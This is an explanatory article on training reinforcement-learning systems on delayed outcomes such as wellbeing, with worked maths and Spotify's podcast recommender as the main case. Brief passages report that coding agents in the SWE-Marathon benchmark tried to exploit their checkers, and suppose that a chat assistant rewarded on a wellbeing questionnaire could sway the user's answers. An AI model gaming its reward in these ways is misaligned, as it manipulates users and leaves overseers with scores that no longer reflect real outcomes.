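# Can reinforcement learning train AI on delayed outcomes such as user wellbeing?

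## What a learning system needs from a delayed outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to make high scores more likely. It has produced programs that beat the best human players of board games and video games, and since about 2022 developers have also used it to shape how chat assistants reply.

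The score usually comes quickly, such as when a game ends, a piece of code passes its tests, or a user clicks a thumbs-up. A click, a thumbs-up or a satisfaction rating is an immediate reaction, something the user does or says at once. Much of what people want from a podcast app, a tutoring program or a chat assistant shows only later, such as whether they still listen after two months, remember the algebra at the end of term, feel better, or regret the advice they took. These are delayed outcomes, which nobody can measure until days, weeks or months after the system acted. Training directly on a delayed outcome runs into several separate problems.

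Suppose a chat assistant gives one person 200 replies in a month. At the end of the month, the person fills in a wellbeing questionnaire, and the developer wants to train the assistant on the total score.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lays out the standard vocabulary in full. The **policy** is the assistant's rule for choosing a reply in each situation. For a language model, the rule is a set of probabilities, so it might answer the same message with a comforting reply 60% of the time and a practical suggestion 40% of the time. The **reward** is the number that training aims to increase. Here it is zero after each of the first 199 replies and the questionnaire total after the last. The **horizon** is the time, or number of decisions, over which rewards count, which here is a month or 200 replies.

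The **return** is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the horizon. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay, which in effect shortens the horizon. With a factor of 0.9 per reply, the questionnaire score would be scaled to less than a billionth of its size for the first reply of the month, too little to affect training on that reply. With no discount, all 200 replies have the same return. The **value function** estimates the expected return from a given situation or action. In this example, it would predict a person's questionnaire total from how their month has gone so far.

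### The policy-gradient update

The simplest way to learn from the questionnaire is a policy-gradient update. The policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers inside the model, its parameters, written θ. For each reply there is a direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this reply becomes more probable in that situation. The update adds up all 200 directions and multiplies the sum by one number:

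$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{200}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the questionnaire total, $b$ is a baseline such as the average total across people, $s_t$ is the situation before reply $t$, $a_t$ is the reply, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy assigned to it. The update makes all 200 replies a little more probable after a better-than-average month and a little less probable after a worse one. The developer averages these updates over many people and adjusts the policy slightly in the resulting direction.

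The method is right on average, even though it can reward a useless recipe on Friday because of good advice on Tuesday. The assistant picks its replies partly at random, so among many people in the same situation at reply 37, chance alone decides who gets the comforting reply and who gets the practical one. Their jobs, illnesses and earlier conversations balance out between the two groups. Any difference that remains in the questionnaire totals comes from reply 37 and what followed because of it.

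The balance holds only over many samples. In the Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients*, Liu calls the estimate "unbiased but usually high variance", since one return is a noisy measure of every action that preceded it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says the same problem arises in language models because every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same return, whatever it contributed. GRPO, a widely used method that scores several attempts at one task against each other, still gives every token in an attempt the same value. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) judges this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts but becomes less informative as attempts get longer.

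### Four difficulties

Delayed outcomes are hard to learn from for four reasons, and the delay people often cite is only one of them. Each makes learning harder in a different way.

**Delay** in the strict sense means that the score comes late. If every update has to wait for a monthly questionnaire about the current policy, the developer gets only twelve updates a year. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an avowedly speculative essay, estimates that taking a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfection requires a few hundred to a few thousand updates, with strong gains sometimes after ten. Ten monthly updates are feasible, but a hundred would take more than eight years. Recruiting more users makes each update more accurate but doesn't shorten the wait for the next one.

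Delay can cause some algorithms to credit the wrong actions, though it does not in itself make a score less accurate. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that many algorithms use recency as a rule of thumb for assigning credit. These would reinforce whatever the assistant happened to write in the last days before the questionnaire.

**Noise** is variation in the outcome from causes other than the system's actions. A person's wellbeing over a month depends on sleep, money, family and health, and the questionnaire adds measurement error. The important quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the action's effect compared with this variation. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish this from delay, since an action may have a strong effect that appears late, or hardly any effect at all.

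Noise costs people, and a rule of thumb from medical statistics gives the number. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared*, proposed it for trials that compare the averages of two groups:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}\ \text{per group}$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome across people. The rule assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. With $n$ people per group, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD, so $n = 2(1.96+0.84)^2/d^2$,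 or about $15.7/d^2$.

One of Lehr's examples compares two treatments whose averages differ by 3 points on a measure with a variance of 28. The standard deviation is about 5.3 points, so the effect size is about 0.57 and the trial needs about 50 people per group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, and one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

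**Credit assignment** is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions caused the outcome. It would remain even without noise, because a questionnaire total affected only by the 200 replies would still give one equation with 200 unknowns. A value function can help by predicting the final total after each reply. If the prediction rises from 61 to 62 after reply 37, the developer can credit that reply with one point immediately, instead of having all 200 replies share one score. But the developer has to train the value function on the same noisy questionnaires, and its errors bias the training.

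**Non-stationarity** means that the user, the system, or the relationship between them changes before the outcome is measured. For example, the user may start a new job, the developer may release a new model, or a reassuring phrase that helped in the first week may irritate the user by the fourth. These changes cause bias that more data of the same kind cannot remove, because the questionnaire results reflect a policy or a user population that no longer exists.

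*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how old data affected the training of OpenAI Five, a system that plays a team video game. At first, OpenAI waited for each game to finish before using its data, so some of the data was several hours and thousands of small updates old. Updates based on it were often "useless or destructive". In later tests, even data a few minutes old slowed training markedly. According to the essay on language models, these models are more sensitive to old data than earlier game-playing systems were.

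Delay therefore makes non-stationarity harder to handle. Our developer could enrol new users and update the policy every day, but each questionnaire would then reflect replies from a policy about thirty updates old. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each month of replies by how much more or less probable they are under the new policy than under the old one. But the ratios multiply over a month's 200 replies, so if each reply is just 10% more probable under the new policy, that month gets a weight of about 190 million. A handful of such months would outweigh the data from all other users. Liu's notes therefore treat the correction as local, meaning it is reliable only while the two policies stay close.

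### Comparing policies and rewarding actions

A developer can use the questionnaire in two ways, which need very different amounts of data. They can give half the users policy A and the other half policy B, then keep the policy whose group scores better. Or they can use the scores to reward individual replies, as the policy-gradient update does.

Suppose policy B differs from A in one habit, such as asking a question before giving advice, and that following the habit in all 200 replies raises the questionnaire total by 0.2 SD. MRC CBU's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* classes that as a small effect. By Lehr's rule, the developer would need 400 people per group to detect it, or 800 in all. If the effects of the replies add up, so that each contributes 0.001 SD, detecting the effect of the habit in reply 37 alone would take 16 million people per group.

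The policy-gradient update does better than that because it pools what all 200 replies have in common. But if the assistant decides at random before each reply whether to ask a question, nearly everyone gets about a hundred replies with a question and a hundred without, give or take seven. People's months then hardly differ in how often the assistant asked questions, so detecting the effect of asking questions takes about 160,000 people, 200 times as many as comparing whole policies.

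That factor is 200 because there are 200 replies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, show that when individual actions have little correlation with the return, the variance of a policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. They instead make one random change to the policy's parameters, keep it for a whole episode, and compare the returns of many such variants. The corresponding part of the variance then does not depend on the number of steps. For recommendations, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, prove that estimating the long-term effect of a single choice carries a related penalty.

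Comparing whole policies also has drawbacks. It evaluates each policy only as a whole, and someone must devise the policies beforehand. Salimans and colleagues turn comparison into a training method by testing many random variants on up to 1,440 parallel workers, but those workers were simulating robots and video games. A developer who did the same with a chat assistant would have to give every random variant to real people for a month. A delayed outcome can therefore provide enough information to choose between two finished assistants but far too little to train either of them reply by reply.

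### Long horizons with good scores

Still, a long horizon does not by itself prevent a system from learning. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, takes about 20,000 actions in a game that lasts about 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues found that an already skilled version won more often as they lengthened its horizon, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of actions).

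OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, training on a batch of about two million frames every two seconds. Although it had an almost unlimited supply of games, each with a clear result, the team did not train it on winning alone. They also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources, and considered these rewards important for success.

Software is a closer parallel to the questionnaire, since an attempt at a hard programming task can take hours and earn a single pass or fail at the end. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all fail. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by saving the whole disk and the conversation after every turn. The model reviews its failed attempts using the test results, picks a point to resume from, and tries a different continuation. For each task, the training compares eight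 attempts, two from the beginning and three branches from each of those. On one set of difficult tasks, this raised a model's success rate from 62.7% to 84.3%, while standard GRPO reached 74.5%.

Saved states also help with credit assignment. Zhang proves that if you restore exactly the same state, change one action and run both versions under the same conditions, the average difference in their final scores is an unbiased estimate of what that action contributed. This can't be done with real users, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state and send a different reply.

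The quality of the score matters as much as the chance to repeat. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord calculates that a model trained only on final results gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this reasoning but argues that the one bit is almost pure signal, because it concerns exactly the task being trained. This seems a fair explanation of why training on tests works so well, but it applies poorly to the questionnaire, which is just as sparse and mostly reflects things the assistant didn't affect.

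*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published by Interconnects in 2025, was mildly pessimistic about training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, because hard problems need many attempts in parallel. That pessimism now looks misplaced for software. Hard problems still seem to need parallel attempts, though, and a learning system can't try the same month of someone's life many times in parallel.

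Even a score that is easy to obtain repeatedly needs protection against cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) gave coding systems twenty very long tasks and found that in 13.8% of attempts the system tried to exploit the environment or the checking program instead of doing the work as intended. An assistant rewarded for high scores on a wellbeing questionnaire could similarly influence the user's answers without improving their wellbeing, because it talks to the user every day.

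## Spotify's podcast recommendations: training for the next sixty days

Spotify trains part of its podcast recommendations on a delayed outcome. When the app suggests a podcast that a user has never played, the choice depends partly on how many days in the next two months the user will probably return to it. Spotify (2021) had presented reinforcement learning as a way to look past "instant gratification" to long-term reward. Maystre and colleagues, who built the podcast system, report that it serves hundreds of millions of listeners.

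Earlier recommendation systems had used much shorter horizons than two months. One reinforcement learning system at YouTube counted viewing only until the user's session ended. Two others, one for products and one for news articles, applied discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 per recommendation. With a factor of 0.4, a reward that arrives five recommendations later keeps about 1% of its value.

### Three obstacles

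Maystre and colleagues illustrate the task with an invented listener who searches for the word "podcast", gets a personalised suggestion for Podcast X and tries it. Over the next weeks the app suggests the show again in other places, and after sixty days the person is still listening. They name three obstacles to learning from such a history: measurement, attribution and coordination.

The effect of one recommendation on two months of listening is hard to measure because it is so small relative to the noise in the data. The researchers compare this to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health. Spotify regularly runs A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the app. Even large tests of substantial, lasting changes to the recommendations often show no difference distinguishable from noise.

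They call credit assignment "attribution". Listening on day sixty may be partly due to the first suggestion, later reminders, or a personalised playlist that came before both. The value of an early choice also depends on later ones, since suggesting Podcast X for the first time may achieve little unless the app shows it again.

Coordination is an organisational problem. Separate teams run the home page, the search page and the playlists, and each tunes its own part for an immediate reaction, such as whether someone plays a search result. Over two months, a listener uses all of these parts, and no single team controls them all.

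### What the direct method costs

The most direct method requires no theory of how people listen. Spotify could take a group of users with similar tastes and choose partly at random which podcast to show them in the banner near the top of the home screen. After each showing, it would add up all the user's listening over the next sixty days, whatever the show and however they found it. The average total after showing Podcast A, minus the average total after showing Podcast B, estimates how much more listening A produces than B. The random choice makes the comparison fair on average, as it did for the chat assistant's replies.

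A short-sighted method would count only the listening that comes straight from the banner. Maystre and colleagues compare it with the direct method in a deliberately simple case where a recommendation has no later effects. There, both methods converge on the same answer and differ only in how noisy they are. Their Lemma 3 shows that the direct method needs more users than the short-sighted one, by a factor of at least the number of recommendations a user receives over their whole time on the app.

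The proof takes a few steps. Suppose the app makes $L$ recommendations a day and users stay for $D$ days on average. The listening from each recommendation has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the rest. The app shows each of the two podcasts $n$ times. An average of $n$ independent amounts has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the variance of the difference between two such averages is the sum of their variances. For the short-sighted method, this gives:

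$$\text{Var}_{\text{immediate}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

The direct method also averages $n$ numbers for each podcast, but each number is now a total. The lemma assumes that users are equally likely to leave on any day, so after each showing they have another $D$ days ahead of them on average, however long they have already stayed. Each total therefore includes the listening from about $LD$ recommendations, and the variances of independent amounts add up:

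$$\text{Var}_{\text{direct}} \ge \frac{2LD\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second variance is at least $LD$ times the first, and larger still in practice because some users stay longer than others. The number of users needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so it grows by the same factor. (The lemma also assumes that the app shows each of the two podcasts rarely, so that the totals after two showings to the same person seldom overlap.)

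With 10 recommendations a day for 60 days, the factor is 600. Suppose the listening from one recommendation has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and Podcast A produces 1 minute more than Podcast B. By Lehr's rule, the short-sighted method needs 1,600 showings of each podcast to detect the difference. The standard deviation of total listening over 600 recommendations is about 245 minutes, so the direct method needs 960,000 showings of each. Spotify would need that much data for every pair of podcasts it compared in every group of similar users. In one of its tests, tens of thousands of podcasts were eligible.

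In this simple case, the other 599 recommendations add noise but no information. But if a good first episode leads to weeks of further listening, the short-sighted method never counts that listening. Spotify needed a way to count the later listening that a recommendation caused while leaving out most other listening.

### Following one show at a time

Maystre and colleagues remove most of the noise by assuming that recommendations benefit people in the long term mainly by helping them form habits with particular shows, such as listening to a news podcast every morning. Recommending a podcast then matters only through its effect on the user's relationship with that podcast, which the system represents by how recently and how often they have played it.

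This assumption has two parts. The first is that recommending X instead of Y doesn't change how much the user later listens to any third show. The second is that once someone has tried X, how they found it doesn't affect how often they return, so a person who discovered it through a banner will return as often as a similar person who discovered it through search.

The value of suggesting an unfamiliar show then reduces to a short formula:

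$$\text{score} = P(\text{first stream}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

The system scores a show by multiplying the chance of a first stream, meaning the user's first listen to the show, by 1 plus the expected return days. The 1 counts the day of the first stream, and the return days are those among the next 59 on which the user is expected to play the show again. Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first stream and 2 expected return days, while a history series has a 5% chance and 9 return days. The interviews score 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and the history series scores 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5. The system therefore suggests the history series, whereas one that maximised first streams would suggest the interviews.

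Spotify already had a well-tuned model of the probability of a first stream. To predict return days, the researchers counted the days on which people who had discovered each show more than sixty days earlier came back to it. Spotify already represented each user's tastes as a list of numbers. For each show, the researchers fitted a matching list of weights to turn those numbers into a predicted count of return days. If a show had few past listeners, they pulled its weights towards a prior estimate.

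Training on old records avoids a sixty-day wait for each update, because the sixty days have already passed for the people in the records. Discoveries from anywhere in the app can serve as training data, and the shows in one test had a median of 7,000 discoveries each. Spotify later developed a separate method for new shows, which have no such records. The formula also eases the coordination problem, because each team keeps its own model of immediate reactions and a central team supplies the predictions of return days.

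In reinforcement learning terms, the predicted return days are a value function for a single show. The system uses them to make one improvement to one part of the existing policy. If the estimates were exact, choosing the highest-scoring show for the banner and leaving the rest of the app unchanged could never reduce the expected long-term total. But the method can't find improvements that require changing several parts of the app together.

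The method also relies on the rest of the app staying roughly the same. People in the old records returned to a show partly because the app kept reminding them about it. If another team removed those reminders, the predictions would be too high until new records accumulated. This is a mild form of non-stationarity. Spotify can detect it by comparing predicted and actual return days, but only after a delay.

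### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The short formula works only for shows that are new to the user. Someone who plays a podcast every morning will very probably play it tomorrow whether or not the app suggests it. If the system credited its suggestion with all that listening, it would keep recommending what people already play. The general version of the formula subtracts what would have happened without the recommendation:

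$$\text{credit} = \big[P(\text{listen} \mid \text{shown}) - P(\text{listen} \mid \text{not shown})\big] \times \big[(1 + V_{\text{listen}}) - V_{\text{no listen}}\big]$$

The probabilities are for whether the user listens to the show today. $V_{\text{listen}}$ is the number of future days they will play it if they listen today, and $V_{\text{no listen}}$ is the number if they don't.

Suppose a user plays a news podcast nearly every morning and has mostly stopped playing a comedy series. Recommending the news podcast raises the chance that they play it today from 90% to 92%, and playing it today raises the number of later days they are expected to play it from 44 to 45. Counting today, that is two extra days, so the recommendation's credit is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 days. Recommending the comedy raises the chance from 5% to 25%, and playing it today raises the expected later days from 4 to 12. Its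 credit is 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 days, 45 times as much. Without the subtractions, the news podcast would have scored about 42 and the comedy about 3.

The subtraction hardly matters for unfamiliar shows. In an experiment, Spotify selected a new show for each user in a holdback group as usual but never displayed it. Those users were about ten times less likely to discover the show than users who saw the suggestion. People rarely find a particular podcast by themselves because so many are available, so the researchers rounded the subtracted terms to zero.

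Maystre and colleagues also applied the general formula to past data for three podcasts. The estimated effect of a recommendation was often largest among people who had not been listening much, and the pattern differed by show. One podcast gained most from recommendations to newcomers, while another did better with people who had once listened often and then stopped. These results are correlations in past data, and they had not yet tested the general formula in an experiment.

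### Two randomised tests

Spotify first tested the short formula on the home-screen banner, for a week in twelve markets. In each market, editors picked 3 to 74 podcasts that were original and exclusive to Spotify, and each user received one suggestion for a show they had never played. Spotify then recorded their listening to that show for sixty days.

Spotify randomly assigned users to four groups. In the control group, the app suggested the show the user was most likely to stream for the first time, counting a stream as at least 30 seconds of listening. In the main treatment group, it used the score above. In the other two groups, it used variants based on each show's average number of return days, without adjusting that average to the user's tastes. All four methods picked the same show for 37% of users, so the comparison covers only the other 63%.

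Among these affected users, the long-term score led to 81% more minutes with the suggested show than in the control group, and 32% more days of listening to it. People were less likely to try the suggested shows, but they kept playing the ones they tried. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so the increase did not come from just a few devoted listeners.

Minutes rose much more than days, which implies about 37% more listening per active day. The system had learned only from days, so the extra minutes were a side effect of the shows it chose. This side effect happened to suit Spotify, but it shows that training on one measure can shift another even more.

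The banner test also checked the assumption that it doesn't matter how people find a show. The predictions of return days were based on data from people who had discovered shows all over the app, including through search, and they almost perfectly matched the behaviour of people who discovered the shows through the banner. This is good evidence for the assumption, since people who search for a show might well have been more committed to it than people who tapped on an advertisement.

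Maystre and colleagues then used the same experiment to measure how much data the assumption saves. They treated the control method and the long-term method as two possible actions and estimated the value of each in several ways. One estimate averaged all the podcast listening a person did in the sixty days. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, it was too noisy to show a difference between the two methods. Its standard error was more than 350 times that of an estimate based on the formula. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so averaging all listening would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise.

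Counting only listening to the suggested show removed much of the noise, and using other people's past listening removed more. The factor is far larger than the 600 in the worked example, probably in part because the lemma treats each bit of listening as independent. But someone who loves podcasts listens a lot every day, so the differences between people build up over two months.

The figure of 120,000 is illustrative, because Spotify no longer had the original historical data and the researchers used part of the test data in its place. The comparison also covers only precision. If a recommendation had important effects on other shows, the formula would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

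The second test was important because it measured podcast listening across the whole app. For nine weeks, Spotify placed a row of suggestions called "Shows you might like" near the top of the home screen. A separate program, which did not change during the test, picked about a hundred candidates for each user from tens of thousands of podcasts. Only the order in which the row displayed them differed between groups, and users stayed in the same group throughout.

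In the eighth week, the users whose suggestions followed the long-term score spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall than the control group. Over the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered podcasts, including ones they found elsewhere in the app. Also, 5.4% more users found a new show that they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total.

The 1.7% gain covers all podcast listening and came from reordering one row on one screen, so it isn't directly comparable to the 81%, which covers one suggested show among people whose suggestion changed. The gain in weekly listening took many weeks to develop fully, so a test that stopped early would have badly underestimated it. In terms of the earlier questionnaire example, Spotify used the noisy overall outcome to compare whole policies and a much narrower outcome to reward single actions.

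### Effects that the formula leaves out

Maystre and colleagues assume that a recommendation affects only one show, though they acknowledge that this leaves out several effects that probably occur. A successful suggestion may replace other listening or make someone more interested in podcasts in general, while a poor one may annoy them enough that they close the app. Their model also treats the chance that a user leaves Spotify as fixed, whatever the app recommends, so a system built on it can't learn that certain suggestions drive people away.

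Total podcast listening rose by 1.7% in the nine-week test, so the new shows didn't only take time from other podcasts. They may still have taken time from music. According to a 2021 industry report quoted by Jones and Morris, more than a quarter of music streaming users were listening to less music because of podcasts. The test results cover only podcasts, so they don't show how much of the increase was additional listening and how much came from music.

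A recommendation can also change the mix of what someone hears. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier Spotify experiment on podcast suggestions, with about 900,000 users in seventeen countries. Some users received suggestions based on their music listening, and others received the most popular podcasts among people of similar age and background. The personalised suggestions increased the number of podcasts that people streamed but made each person's listening less varied. A score that adds up the return days for each show separately does not account for this change.

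These omissions are acceptable if Spotify's goal is total listening, but they matter more if the goal is to benefit the listener. Maystre and colleagues speak of long-term user satisfaction, but the system counts days with a show. A day counts the same whether the episode taught the listener something, passed the time on a train or kept them up too late. A five-part course that someone finishes and remembers for years adds at most five days to the count, while a daily show that they half regret can add sixty. The sixty-day target is better than a click at distinguishing a lasting habit from passing curiosity, but it doesn't measure whether the habit is good for the listener.

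### Would the same approach work for wellbeing?

To apply this approach to wellbeing, a developer would need an event through which a reply affects the user, as a podcast recommendation does through the first stream. If a chat assistant suggests that a lonely user phone a friend, for example, that event is the call. The developer could estimate the suggestion's effect by multiplying the increase in the probability of a call by the benefit of a call.

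Measuring the two steps separately could take far fewer people. Suppose the suggestion raises the share of people who call from 30% to 50%, and a call raises wellbeing a month later by 0.1 SD. The suggestion then raises average wellbeing by 0.02 SD. By Lehr's rule, detecting this directly takes 40,000 people per group. Detecting the change in calls takes about a hundred per group, and detecting the benefit of a call would take 1,600 per group if the developer could randomly assign who calls. The developer could then reuse the estimated benefit for every other suggestion that leads to a call.

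Nobody can decide at random who phones a friend. The developer could look at people who call unprompted, as Spotify looked at people who found shows through search, but those people may already have closer friends or feel better than others. Spotify had the same problem, but it could check its predictions against sixty days of listening that the app recorded automatically. The developer would have to send questionnaires to thousands of people and repeat the check for every kind of event.

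Spotify's method assumes that each recommendation affects listening to only one show. A similar assumption about wellbeing would be even harder to defend. Spotify can measure listening time for each show separately and ignore everything except the show it suggested, but no part of a wellbeing score belongs to a particular phone call or reply. A reply's side effects may also be its most important effects. An assistant that comforts someone every evening might make each evening better while the person gradually sees less of their friends, and a formula that credited each reply with its own small benefit would miss that loss. The approach is more credible for narrow suggestions with results the developer can observe, such as a breathing exercise or a regular bedtime, than for open conversation.

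## Early signals in place of late outcomes: new podcasts and return visits to a video platform

Spotify's sixty-day method had no past listeners to learn from for new shows, so it gave them all the same default number of return days. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify learned to judge new shows sooner by using each day of listening as it came in. The paper extends work by McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), published under the same main title.

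Both papers treat recommending new shows as a bandit, a learning problem where each decision earns its own reward and does not change later situations. Every day, the system picks a show for each of many users. The reward is the number of days, out of the next sixty, on which the user plays that show. The system can learn about a show only by recommending it, and each recommendation of a poor show uses up a chance to suggest a better one.

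### What delay costs a bandit

Bandit theory judges a system by its shortfall, which is the reward that the best show would have earned minus the reward that the chosen shows did earn. (The technical term is "regret", but it has nothing to do with users regretting anything.) Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average shortfall per user when results take $d$ days to arrive and nothing useful is visible before then. Leaving out a small rounding term, the limit after $T$ days is:

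$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{d}{T}\, s\sqrt{2\ln N} \;+\; 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln N}{Tm}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of shows and $m$ is the number of users per day. The standard deviation of the average reward across shows is $s$, and the standard deviation of rewards across listeners to the same show is $\sigma$.

Only the first term contains the delay. $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is a slightly high estimate of the gap between the best of $N$ shows and an average one, so this term is the loss from guessing for $d$ days, averaged over $T$ days. With 200 shows and an $s$ of 3 return days, the gap is about 10 return days per user. The average loss is the full 10 return days per user after 60 days, and about 1 after 600 days. More users per day shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Perfect early feedback would eliminate the first term.

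A fixed set of shows would incur this cost only once, but new podcasts come out all the time.

### Updating the forecast every day

A listener's early activity helps predict their sixty-day total. Someone who has played a show on eight of the first ten days will probably finish with a high total, and someone who hasn't returned by then will probably finish with a low one. Zhang and colleagues call this early information progressive feedback.

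They turn it into a forecast with a Bayesian filter, a procedure that starts from a prior belief and revises it with each new observation. The prior comes from older shows that already have the full sixty days of data. It includes the typical listening pattern, how much shows differ from each other, how much listeners of the same show differ, and how strongly early days predict later ones.

Suppose that older shows averaged 6 return days over the full period, with an SD of 3 between shows. In the first week alone they averaged 1 return day, with an SD of 0.4 between shows, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.8. A new show comes out, and its first 100 listeners return on 1.5 days in the first week on average. Individual listeners vary with an SD of 1.5 days, so this average has a variance of 1.5²/100 = 0.0225 from chance alone. The filter revises the forecast as follows:

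$$\text{forecast} = 6 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.4 \times 3}{0.4^2 + 0.0225}\times(1.5 - 1.0) \approx 8.6 \text{ return days}$$

The fraction converts a surprise in the first week into a change in the sixty-day forecast. It is smaller when there are few listeners, because the surprise is then more likely to be chance. The same calculation reduces the forecast's SD from 3 days to 2.0. With 10 listeners, the forecast would be 7.2 days with an SD of 2.6. With a million, it would be 9.0 days with an SD of 1.8, and more first-week listeners could not reduce the SD further, because the remaining uncertainty is about weeks that haven't happened yet. Spotify's version treats all sixty days as separate measurements and can use every listener's unfinished record.

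The **value of progressive feedback** measures how much the early results add to what can be learned from complete results about a show's average reward. In this model, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the uncertainty without the early results to the uncertainty with them, which in the example is ln(3/2.0), or about 0.41. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on the shortfall is then multiplied by $e^{-0.41}$, or about 0.66, a cut of about a third. Early results that added no information would have a value of zero and leave the limit unchanged.

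### Choosing under uncertainty

The system uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, to decide how often to recommend a show it has little data on. For each user, it draws one random value from its current forecast for each show, then recommends the show with the highest value.

Suppose the new show competes with one established show that reliably brings 8 return days. Before anyone has heard the new show, its forecast is 6 return days with an SD of 3, so a random draw from that forecast exceeds 8 for about 25% of users, who get the new show. After the good first week, that share rises to about 62%. If the first 100 listeners had instead averaged only half a return day, the forecast would have fallen to 3.4, and about 1% of users would still get the show.

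This randomness also helps when results are delayed. McDonald and colleagues point out that some other bandit algorithms always choose the show with the most optimistic estimate, so they switch shows only when their estimates change. If results arrive slowly, such an algorithm can keep choosing the same show for a long time, while Thompson sampling keeps trying several shows that could plausibly be the best.

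Zhang and colleagues simulated their progressive-feedback method with real listening records for 200 podcasts. They compared it with a version that waited for complete sixty-day results, one that used only whether people came back the next day, and a hypothetical one that received all sixty days of results immediately. The next-day version was the only one that kept losing reward at a steady rate, because a return on day two is a poor guide to lasting interest. The waiting version did about as badly until day sixty and then improved. The progressive-feedback method did only slightly worse than the hypothetical version.

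In another simulation, 60 shows were available at any time and a new one replaced the oldest each day. A show therefore left the catalogue about when its first complete results arrived, and waiting for those results worked no better than using next-day returns. Progressive feedback reduced the total shortfall by more than half.

These gains depended on the prior. When the researchers used a prior with no information from older shows, the method did about as badly as waiting for the complete outcomes. Early signals save time only for a developer who has already collected many complete outcomes and can learn from them how the two are related.

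Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group got suggestions from the earlier sixty-day method, and the other group got them from the same method with the filter added. The two groups saw almost the same number of suggestions for recently released shows. For each of these suggestions, the group with the filter had nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more listening time in the next sixty days. The system had shifted suggestions away from shows that people soon dropped. Across all shows on that part of the home screen, listening time per suggestion rose by more than 10%, although slightly fewer suggestions led to a first listen.

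The test did not include Thompson sampling, because the teams did not consider deliberate exploration a priority. It is therefore evidence only for the forecasts. The figures count only listening that began with a tap on a suggestion, so they don't measure how much total podcast listening rose.

### Signals that predict visits five months later

Spotify's early signal is unusually reliable because the first days of listening are part of the sixty-day total. A company that wants people to visit its video platform more often months from now has to rely on behaviour that is less closely related to the outcome.

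Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for such behaviour on a Google platform with billions of users. They do not name the platform, but it is probably YouTube, because they modified a recommender that Google had developed there. They followed 2 million infrequent visitors for twenty weeks, and only 2.3% became frequent visitors. In a forty-week analysis, those who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks. Some did so within a month, while others alternated between visiting often and visiting rarely for much longer. A reward that depended on this change would be zero for almost everyone and usually months late for the rest.

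The researchers computed about a dozen measures of each person's behaviour in the first four weeks, such as how varied their viewing was, how often they repeated items and how soon they returned to each page. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had watched similar amounts at the start, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%.

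The two most consistent predictors were the variety of topics a person watched and the time between their visits to the homepage. The researchers built each of them into the reward of a recommender that already learned by policy gradients. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when viewing is spread more evenly over more topics, and multiplied the original reward for a watched item by:

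$$e^{\,5\,(\text{entropy after} \,-\, \text{entropy before})}$$

Suppose someone has watched five cooking videos and five football videos in two weeks, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If they then watch a gardening video, the entropy rises to 0.93, so the reward for that video is multiplied by about 3.3. If they watch another cooking video instead, the entropy falls very slightly, and the reward for that video is reduced by 2%. An unwatched video gets no reward, however unfamiliar its topic. For the other signal, the researchers multiplied the reward by 11 if the person came back to the homepage within a set time and watched something properly.

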